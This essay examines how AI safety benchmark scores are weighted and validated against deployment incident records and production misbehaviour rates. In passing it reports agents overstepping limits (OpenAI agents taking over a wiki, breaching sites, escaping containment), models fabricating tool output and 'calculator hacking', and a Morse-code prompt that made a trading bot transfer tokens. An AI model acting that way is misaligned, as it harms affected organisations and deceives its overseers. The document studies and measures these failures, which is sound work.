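Some model rankings don't depend on the weights. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than its sister model GPT-6.2 Sol, and Sol did better than Gemini 4 Neon, on all three tests that Gray Swan lists first: chemical misuse, biological misuse and reward hacking. Any positive weights on those tests would rank the three models in the same order, though some of the gaps may be due to chance. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for the cheating rate of Claude Opus 5.5, whose measured rate was 4.1%.

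Models from the same developer also tend to resemble each other. On StrongReject, a test that uses 31 jailbreak methods, 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. A correlation between two tests across 20 models from a few developers may therefore mostly reflect differences between developers.

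General capability may be another shared factor, since a more knowledgeable model may score better without being any more careful. The overconfidence test in the Risk Index compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions. If a model always states 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 20% to 50%, its overconfidence falls from 70 points to 40, although it has become no better at identifying which of its answers are wrong. If scores on several tests in a composite improve with capability, equal weights will count capability several times.

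The existing composites do not simply reproduce capability rankings. In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on both of the Center for AI Safety's capability rankings but ninth on its Risk Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, close behind on capability, was the safest model, with a score of 33.6. The security company F5's CASI index measures how well models resist common jailbreaks and prompt injections. In August 2026, F5 Labs' *Capability is closing the open closed gap* reported that xAI's most capable model so far had the lowest CASI score on the list, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for its predecessor, Grok 4.3. Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01 in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* that month. These are striking cases rather than a random sample, so they don't show how capability and safety scores typically correlate.

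Weights matter most when doing better on one test means doing worse on another. As the Center describes the six tests in the Risk Index, none penalises refusing a harmless request, so a model that refused every request would do well on most of them. Adding a test that penalises such refusals would make the index more complete, but it would probably correlate negatively with some of the other tests. The new test belongs in the composite if the criterion counts useless refusals as deployment failures, but it may not if the criterion counts only harmful answers.

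### Severity times likelihood

The individual benchmarks that go into composites also have weighting problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail, which treats every failure as equally bad. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with prior research, industry standards or usage policies. Of the 210, 81% test only for risks that researchers had already identified and verified. When a benchmark such as HarmBench reports a single success rate for attacks across very different kinds of harm, the weight of each kind depends on how many prompts test for it.

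The review recommends borrowing the engineering definition of risk as severity multiplied by likelihood. For likelihood, it proposes this adjustment:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests that fall in the category

Yu and colleagues apply their formula to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. They take its refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the shares from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column shows the results of applying the formula to their figures.

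| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused requests per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper lists about 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. These figures do not follow from the formula and put the two categories in the wrong order.

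These shares act as predictive weights. They come from how people use chatbots instead of from expert opinion or a regression on past failures, so a developer can calculate them without failure records. Sexual content gets about 120 times the weight of self-harm. One category would dominate a composite built this way, and equal weights would approximate it badly unless the refusal rates were highly correlated.

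The formula relies on the doubtful assumption that real requests in a category are as dangerous, and as hard to refuse, as the benchmark's prompts. Many real requests involving sexual content are probably for fiction that the model is allowed to write, and benchmark designers often deliberately choose difficult prompts, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The frequencies could be wrong by a large factor, and the paper does not compare them with observed failure rates.

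The next step is to put severity on a scale. By the figures in the table, one self-harm failure would need to count about 800 times as much as one involving sexual content for the two categories to contribute equally to the total. For copyright, Yu and colleagues estimate the yearly damages in dollars. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate on the benchmark by the share of requests that attempt a jailbreak (1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (0.2%), 3.6 million requests a year and average damages of $31,591. This gives about $13,600 a year, which they round to $10,000 because each factor is a rough guess. For a test of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress, they asked experts to convert a clinical scale of 0 to 3 into severities of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.

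That test also shows that multiplying by exposure changes what a score measures. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol had an estimated burden of harm 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The burdens differ because the researchers put ChatGPT's share of teenage users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The total burden would be useful to a public health agency but would mislead a parent choosing between the two chatbots.

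Developers are also starting to rate the severity of individual jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating modelled on CVSS, the expert-weighted score for software vulnerabilities. The proposed rating covers how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broadly it works and how easy it is to use. Capability is about severity and ease of use is partly about likelihood, so a single rating would mix the two kinds of weight unless users could also see the separate parts.

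A perfect score on a test for a rare harm may provide almost no information. Suppose a model answers 520 harmful prompts without failing, and the developer wants to know whether its true failure rate is 1% or 0.5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that this result shifts the odds towards 0.5% by a factor of about 14. The factor is only 1.3 for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and the odds barely move for rates of 0.001% and 0.0005%. A composite that gives equal credit for clean results on insults and on help with weapons would therefore give weak evidence about weapons the same weight as strong evidence about insults.

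Better tests can supply the missing information that reweighting can't. In Kaur's example, an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. When the failure rate in question is 0.1%, one failed attempt with this attack is as reassuring as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary test prompts. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models deserves no predictive weight, despite its high success rate.

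## What records of AI deployment failures can and cannot measure

To fit weights to these tests, a developer needs to know how often each earlier model failed in use. Public collections list thousands of AI incidents, but only those that somebody noticed and wrote about. Developers can measure failure rates in their own traffic, but they publish few results.

### Three public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, whose editors work from news articles, court filings and other public documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Before adding an incident, an editor checks that a specific event occurred, that an identifiable AI system helped cause it, that somebody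 suffered or narrowly escaped harm, and that the evidence is adequate. Failures that occur only within a benchmark test normally don't qualify, so benchmark results used as predictors aren't also counted among the outcomes being predicted. One entry usually stands for one event, however many articles describe it. In mid-November 2026 the highest entry number on the database's home page was 1828. The number of separate incidents may be slightly lower, because editors retire duplicates.

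The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a much larger and almost fully automated monitor. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models read news stories and sort the events into incidents, where AI led to harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. Each entry is a cluster of articles about one event. The software adds articles to a cluster for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event.

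In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, up from 14,652 in early May. That is about 22 new entries a day, although the methodology page gives the average as 10 in one place and 30 in another. Entries from two days in November include a fraudster's use of ChatGPT to forge documents for a £154 million takeover bid and 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas. They also include Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts and Norway's limits on new data centres, neither of which a safety test of a model could be expected to predict.

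*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection from the evaluation group METR, is far smaller but closer to what safety tests measure. Each entry describes an AI agent misbehaving, and METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The collection includes 24 cases that an AI agent found in public documents and two that companies shared anonymously. Of the public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Thirteen concern Anthropic's Mythos Preview and one concerns Opus 4.6. These counts probably depend mostly on how much each developer chose to write about each model, so weights fitted to them would count Anthropic's openness as evidence of danger.

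### The cases OpenAI has published

OpenAI's disclosures in 2026 show how much a public record depends on what a company decides to report. In early September, outside researchers described roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that OpenAI's agents had taken over. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had quickly disclosed a breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because that was a security incident. It had considered the wiki episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described.

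OpenAI published six more cases on September 16 and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). It disclosed four more in October. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, put the total at 19, most of them from May or June. OpenAI rated two of the latest four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

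The published cases are also far fewer than the organisations affected. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by September 26, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). One case may involve many organisations, so both figures can be right, but a researcher counting failures would have to decide whether the wiki takeover was one failure or 17,000. The cases are useful for learning how agents go wrong, but they can't show whether OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than those of a company that discloses less.

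### Reports required by law

Mandatory reporting could reduce this dependence on what companies volunteer. In November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea required incident reports specifically for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026). New York will join them on January 1, 2027, when its RAISE Act takes effect. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the law's revenue threshold and deadline.

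| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Yes |
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | Critical safety incidents, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Serious incidents with general-purpose models that pose systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or two days for the most severe |
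| Who receives reports | State Office of Emergency Services | State government | The EU's AI Office |
| Public data | Anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027 | None yet | None found |

California's SB 53 sets a high threshold. It covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A chatbot that insults users or an agent that deletes a customer's files would not normally qualify. After the wiki takeover, Fortune (2026) reported that no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but would not say when.

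None of these laws seems to have produced data that anyone outside government could use to fit weights. California's summaries may not help either, because a researcher can't match an anonymous incident to a model's test scores. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability well, since companies are less willing to report when a report may lead to a fine.

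### Why counts have to be divided by use

Even a complete list of incidents would not be a list of failure rates. The number of incidents recorded for a model is

amount of use × failure rate × share of failures recorded

and only the failure rate says how safe the model is. Aviation deals with use by dividing deaths by passenger miles, a measure on which the AI Incident Database reports an 81-fold improvement since 1970. The public collections have no equivalent for AI. Atherton and McGregor warn against presenting their counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, meaning how much people used each system.

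The invented figures below show what happens to weights when failures are not divided by the number of conversations. Two of the four models are very popular. The jailbreak test identifies the models that fail more often per conversation. The bias test does not predict the failure rate, but the popular models happen to do worse on it.

| Model | Jailbreak test (standardised) | Bias test (standardised) | Conversations (millions) | Recorded incidents | Incidents per 100 million conversations |
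|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +1 | 900 | 18 | 2 |
| B | +1 | +1 | 900 | 36 | 4 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 100 | 2 | 2 |
| D | +1 | −1 | 100 | 4 | 4 |

Ranked by incidents, the order from worst to best is B, A, D, C. Ranked by incidents per conversation, B and D tie for worst, and A is as safe as C. Least-squares regression on the raw counts gives

incidents = 15 + 5 × jailbreak score + 12 × bias score

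so the bias test gets more than twice the weight of the jailbreak test, purely because it identifies the popular models. Fitted to the rates instead, the jailbreak test gets all the weight and the bias test none.

The choice of criterion also determines which weighting method appears to predict better. Weights fitted to incident counts have a validity of 0.96 against those counts, compared with 0.88 for equal weights. When the criterion is failure rates, the validity of the same fitted weights is only 0.38, compared with 0.71 for equal weights. Adding more models with the same pattern would not fix this, because the error comes from the models' popularity rather than chance.

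Popularity can even reverse the sign of a regression weight. If the two popular models had the better jailbreak scores, they would have 18 incidents each and the other two would have 4 each. A regression on these counts would then predict fewer incidents for models that are easier to jailbreak.

Dividing by use removes this error but introduces others. Model D's rate depends on only four incidents, so chance alone could easily change it by half, while it would typically change B's by about 17%. The same problem made small trucking companies hard to rank. A developer also has to choose the unit of use. An agent that works for six hours with access to a company's files has far more opportunity to do damage than a chatbot that answers one question, but both might count as one conversation.

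### Other faults in the records

Dividing incident counts by use doesn't correct for press attention, which affects the share of failures recorded. If reporters cover 10% of a famous model's failures and 2% of an obscure one's, the famous model will look five times as dangerous even if both fail at the same rate. Atherton and McGregor expect English-language reporting, wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events to be overrepresented. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, shows a sharp rise in OpenAI's incidents in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. More use, more attention and more failures per conversation could each have contributed. Counting articles instead of incidents would further exaggerate the effect of attention. The AI Incident Database's *OpenAI* page lists 46 reports for one entry, about claims that ChatGPT helped plan a mass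 shooting at Florida State University.

Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. The database gained 148 entries between May and July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that reports about an election there had prompted a search for older local cases, and cautions against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

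Most incidents have several causes, and a model's test scores can reflect only some of them. In one of the 148 entries, somebody reportedly used a Morse code prompt to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. The user's intent, the model's response and the bot's permission to move money all contributed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, because investigators need them to tell such causes apart. News articles rarely contain that information. At least 64 of the 148 entries concern scams, political influence or sexual imagery, where much depends on the user's intent.

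The model involved in an incident is often unknown. According to MIT, even the developer is unknown in almost half of the incidents. A careful report may also omit the model's name. Incident 1828 describes agents that tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group, while another firm was running safety tests. Epoch named no models because it had not verified which ones the firm had used. A product name may not identify the model either, since a product like ChatGPT has run on many models. Dropping the unclear cases would bias the record further, because journalists can identify a famous chatbot more easily than the software behind a fake video.

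The entries also vary widely in severity. In November 2026 the database's home page featured one entry for a self-driving bus in Japan that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone, and another for a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. The OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers breaches at several companies in a single entry. Weights fitted to such counts predict how many entries a model will generate, which may have little to do with how much harm it will do.

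Finally, incidents can take years to reach a database. Entries added in mid-2026 include a cryptocurrency scam dated January 2020 and a failure of Google's earthquake alerts in February 2023. This delay makes new models look safer than they are. If a third of a model's incidents reach the database in its first six months, it will seem three times as safe as an older model that fails equally often. Later news about an incident can also create extra entries. An OECD entry dated November 10 covers Australia's plan for an AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website in June. If the OECD's monitor already had an entry for the breach, it now counts the same failure twice.

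### How random error hides differences between weightings

Popularity skews the counts in a consistent direction, so it distorts fitted weights no matter how much data there is. Random errors, such as careless classification or chance variation in small counts, don't favour any particular test, but they make every composite look less accurate than it is.

Suppose the recorded failure rate is the true rate plus an error unrelated to the tests. The error leaves a composite's covariance with the criterion unchanged but increases the criterion's standard deviation. The *reliability* of the criterion is the share of its recorded variance that reflects real differences between models. Since a correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations,

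observed validity = true validity × √reliability

Statisticians call this reduction *attenuation*. It explains the earlier finding that the three-test composite's best validity drops from 0.76 to 0.52 when each model fails only about ten times in the sample. The reliability in that case is 0.47, and multiplying 0.76 by its square root, 0.69, gives 0.52. The validity of equal weights falls by the same factor, from 0.73 to 0.51.

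The gap between the two weightings therefore shrinks from 0.027 to 0.018, which makes it harder to detect. If the data are bell-shaped and the best weights are already known, a study would need about 175 models for the gap to equal two standard errors with a perfect criterion, and about 600 with this one. So finding no difference between equal and tuned weights on noisy incident data would be weak evidence that the weights don't matter. Dividing an observed validity by the square root of the reliability estimates the true validity, but also magnifies the uncertainty.

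Ratings of how serious incidents were may be even noisier. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one expert's ratings have a reliability of roughly 0.31, every predictor's correlation with them would be 0.56 times what it would be with perfectly reliable ratings. Averaging two experts' ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.47, and averaging ten experts' ratings would raise it to about 0.82. Ten incidents are too few to estimate these figures precisely, and adding up many incidents per model would cancel some of the error. Still, anyone who wants to predict harm rather than the number of recorded incidents should probably use several raters.

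### Production rates as the criterion

A developer that samples its own traffic avoids many of these problems because it knows how many conversations it examined, which model produced each one, and when. Williams and colleagues used production rates of this kind at OpenAI, and their findings on how well test scores predicted those rates are the best available evidence on AI models.

The main drawback is that the conversations are private, so outsiders can't check the results. Two developers' rates are also hard to compare if they define misbehaviour differently or use different graders. Pooling models from several developers would give more cases for fitting weights, but only if the developers agreed on the same definition and grader.

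Automated graders also make mistakes, which matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and another in 20. A grader catches 90% of these cases but also wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless conversations. The measured rates are then about 19 and 28, so the second model looks about 1.5 times as bad as the first instead of twice as bad. The ranking is still correct because the grader's error rates are the same for both models. If the safer model's style led the grader to wrongly flag 25 harmless conversations per 100,000, its measured rate would rise to 34 and the ranking would reverse. People can estimate the false alarms by checking a sample of the flagged conversations, but to find the cases the grader missed, they have to read many conversations it didn't flag.

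Sampling also misses very rare harms. If a model gives disastrous advice once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of containing an example. But in a billion conversations a month, the model would give such advice about 100 times. Newspapers and courts might hear of some of those cases, so incident records can reveal dangers that sampling misses, even though they can't give their rate. Incident records can also show what happened outside the conversation. A request for a realistic voice recording may look harmless to a grader until somebody uses the recording in a scam. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that such misuse of AI-generated content is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

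For common failures, such as insults or false claims of having finished a task, production rates are therefore the better criterion for fitting weights. Neither source is likely to supply enough cases per model to fit weights for the rarest and worst harms, so a developer will have to set those weights by judgement.

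## How well evaluation scores have predicted misbehaviour in use

Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) proposed that AI developers should forecast how a model would do on tests they had not yet run, and that regulators could treat poor forecasts as a reason for caution. Few studies have checked such forecasts against real use. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the outcomes they are supposed to stand for. In the fullest check so far, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared forecast rates of misbehaviour with the rates seen in production for four models. They did not combine their tests into a composite score, but they published enough figures for others to try.

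### Four releases and three forecasts

The study covered the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The production rates come from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, of which 11 are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine are kinds of misleading or evasive behaviour, such as inventing a tool's output.

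The study's own method, *deployment simulation*, starts with a random sample of conversations with the previous model. It cuts each one off after a particular user message and has the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then check these replies for misbehaviour, and the share that contain it is the forecast. The method needs no weights because it estimates each misbehaviour rate directly.

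The second forecast uses Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's name for the difficult prompts in its system cards, which it takes from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) confirms that the company also uses these tests in launch decisions. They cover nine of the categories. For each one, the researchers fitted a separate line to the three earlier releases:

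log(production rate) = α × log(test score) + β

The test score here is the share of unsafe replies. The researchers first added half a failure and half a success to every count, because zero has no logarithm. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the line to forecast its production rate.

The third forecast is the no-change baseline, which uses GPT-5.2's production rate as the forecast for GPT-5.4.

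### Predicting the direction of change

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts on nine categories across three transitions from one model to the next, for 27 comparisons in total. In 13 of these, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

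The gap comes entirely from two categories. The methods disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, three in extremism and two in violent wrongdoing. No model gave an unsafe reply to the extremism prompts in Challenging Prompts, so that test always predicted no change in extremism, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without extremism, Challenging Prompts got 7 out of 10 large changes right and the simulation got 9. Also counting small changes, the scores are 16 and 17 out of 24.

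For GPT-5.4 alone, each method correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of the nine categories. This is the only release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so it deserves extra weight, although nine categories are too few to distinguish two methods of similar quality. The test scores clearly contain some information about the direction of change. The extremism result shows that a test every model passes can fail to predict a rise in the behaviour it tests for.

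### Predicting the rate itself

The researchers registered two main hypotheses: that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than the no-change baseline, and that it would forecast them better than Challenging Prompts.

The first hypothesis failed. The simulation came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows before release which categories will change that much, so a developer can't use the simulation only for those.

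Across all three forecast releases, the simulation's predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation arises because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates was 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change baseline. The geometric mean error was a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for the baseline. A high correlation across categories therefore doesn't show that a method can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one.

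The scoring rule also matters. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual count. For a rare behaviour with a true rate of q and a forecast of p, the penalty is approximately

q × ln(q/p) − q + p

The penalty doubles if the predicted and actual rates both double, so common behaviours count for more. The simulation predicted 127 cases of fabricated facts per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 322. This error, a factor of 2.5, added more to the penalty than the simulation's largest error by ratio, a factor of 21. That larger error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have beaten the no-change baseline on average. A score meant to reflect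 harm would need severity weights, which might favour either method.

The second hypothesis did better. The simulation came closer than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers say that this final result should not be called confirmatory. The original forecasts, registered just before GPT-5.4's release, gave a p-value of 0.13. The researchers then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after the release but before inspecting the outcomes, which gave 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, they found a mistake in the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which had made the no-change baseline look worse than it was, so both corrections counted against the simulation.

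The causes of the largest errors may be fixable. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue users' conversations with GPT-5.4, the forecasts still differed from production, so a change in users' requests could not have caused the difference. The simulation had used different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfectly faithful simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

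Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one model's release than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI updates the instructions and other settings around a model after launch. A test score measured once before release can't reflect these weekly changes, so no weighting of the tests could predict all of the variation in production rates.

### What fitting did with three releases

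The study compares the simulation with each of the other methods, but it does not compare the fitted lines with the no-change baseline. The published rates allow that comparison, and the comparisons in the rest of this part are calculated from those rates rather than taken from the study. All rates in the table are per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Test score, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | No-change forecast | Fitted line | Simulation | Actual rate |
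|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 19.0% → 21.0% | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 9.1% → 16.9% | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 3.4% | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
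| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 4.7% → 1.3% | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Typical error (geometric mean) | | 1.6× | 2.9× | 1.5× | |

The fitted lines are closer than the no-change baseline in four of the nine categories, but their typical error is much larger. Two categories cause most of the gap. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies on the test. If the test had 300 prompts, adding half a failure would make the score about 0.17%, which is 46 times lower than GPT-5.2's. This is far outside the range of scores used to fit the line, and the line forecast that the misbehaviour would almost disappear, but it became only slightly less common. For extremism, the line was fitted to three scores of zero, which give no information about how misbehaviour changes with the score. Without these two categories, the typical errors are about 1.6× for the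 fitted lines and 1.5× for no change.

The failed sexual content forecast matters more for the choice of weights, because the fitted weight had the wrong sign. GPT-5.4 did worse on this test than GPT-5.2, and sexual content did become more common in use. But among the three earlier releases, the models with worse test scores happened to have lower production rates, so the fitted line sloped downwards and forecast that the rate would fall by 39%. Fixing the sign in advance, as Dawes recommended, would have avoided this mistake. The line for violent wrongdoing also slopes downwards, but there the wrong sign happened to help, because the test score got worse while the production rate fell.

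Errors like these are unsurprising when two parameters are fitted to three releases. They are evidence against fitting a relation to very few cases, but they don't show that equal weights would do better than tuned ones, because each line uses a single test and so involves no weighting between tests.

A closer counterpart to equal weights would be one slope for all categories, chosen by judgement and applied to the previous model's rate. With a slope of one half, the forecast doubles when the test score quadruples. For the seven categories without the zero-score problem, this rule has a typical error of about 1.3× for GPT-5.4, better than either the fitted lines or assuming no change. But one half is only the value that worked here, and a slope of 1 gives an error of about 1.7×. For the previous release, GPT-5.2, a slope of one half gives an error of 1.46× over eight categories, slightly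 worse than the 1.40× from assuming no change. So there is no good evidence yet that a common slope predicts better than assuming no change, though it avoids forecasts like the one for sexual content.

Test scores can also change for reasons unrelated to safety. In its system card for GPT-5.5, the next model, OpenAI reported that 13.2% of replies to the hate prompts were unsafe, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4. It investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

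### Adding the nine tests together

The same figures allow a rough test of a composite score. The simplest composite is the average of the nine Challenging Prompts scores, and a simple outcome for it to predict is the sum of the nine production rates.

| Model | Average test score | Summed production rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.7% | 195 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 233 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.5% | 225 |
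| GPT-5.4 | 6.4% | 274 |

The correlation between performance on the tests and behaviour in use is −0.14, so the models that did worse on the tests did slightly better in use, if anything. Standardising the eight tests that vary before calculating the correlation changes it to +0.06.

Neither number is evidence that equal weights fail, because with only four models a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Tuned weights could match all four production totals exactly, but that wouldn't be evidence that they predict well. Random numbers in place of the three test scores would fit just as perfectly, since by the formula given earlier they explain k/(n − 1) of the variance on average, which here is 3/3.

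Leaving GPT-5.4 out of the fit shows that a formula can match past totals perfectly and still fail to predict a new one. Any two tests whose scores aren't perfectly correlated can be weighted to reproduce the totals for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 exactly. A formula using the hate and violence tests predicts a total of 288 for GPT-5.4, close to the actual 274. One using harassment and sexual content predicts −215, which is impossible. Because both formulas fit the earlier models perfectly, a developer would have had no statistical reason to prefer the first. In the three-test example, regression needed 24 models to match equal weights, far more than the three used here.

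The individual tests look slightly more predictive than the composite. The rank correlation between the four models' test scores and their production rates averages about 0.35 across the eight usable categories. In individual categories, it ranges from 0.8 for self-harm and non-violent wrongdoing to −0.8 for violent wrongdoing.

The composite does worse partly because the test scores tend to rise and fall together. All eight rose from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, and all eight fell from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2. Production rates were mixed both times, with four rising and four falling in the first transition, and three rising and five falling in the second. The test scores seem to reflect a common factor, perhaps how permissive a model is with hard prompts in general, that has less effect on ordinary traffic. As with the AI Safety Index, no choice of positive weights helps much if the common factor doesn't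 predict failures.

### Public conversations and agreement between tests

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million chats with OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies with the rates in production.

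Within each of 18 categories, the five models were ranked by misbehaviour on WildChat and again by misbehaviour in production. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.57. This figure comes closest to measuring the validity of a safety test, because it compares models with one another instead of comparing common misbehaviours with rare ones. It is higher than the 0.35 for Challenging Prompts, but the models and categories differ, and a rank correlation from four or five models is very imprecise. Averaging over 18 categories reduces this imprecision less than it would if each category had its own set of models.

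Williams and colleagues report a similar result for three of the models. About 64% of the time, replies to WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, roughly what a correlation of 0.42 would give.

Predictions based on WildChat were much less accurate for misbehaviour connected with agents, which are systems that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and promising to work in the background. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others, probably because WildChat contains little work of this kind. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a greeting. A composite based on such conversations might predict insults well but be almost useless for predicting how a developer's coding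 agent will misbehave.

They then compared companies by giving 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and asking GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of those models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that sets up artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

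This match is surprising because the tests are so different. It could mean that a model's behaviour in ordinary conversations indicates how it behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that Petri's overall score may depend heavily on common faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly, in which case both tests would measure general quality. They say they don't know which explanation is right. Both sets of scores also follow a similar trend over time, so the models' release dates could account for part of the agreement. The judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour OpenAI's models, and the second judge they used as a check was also an OpenAI model.

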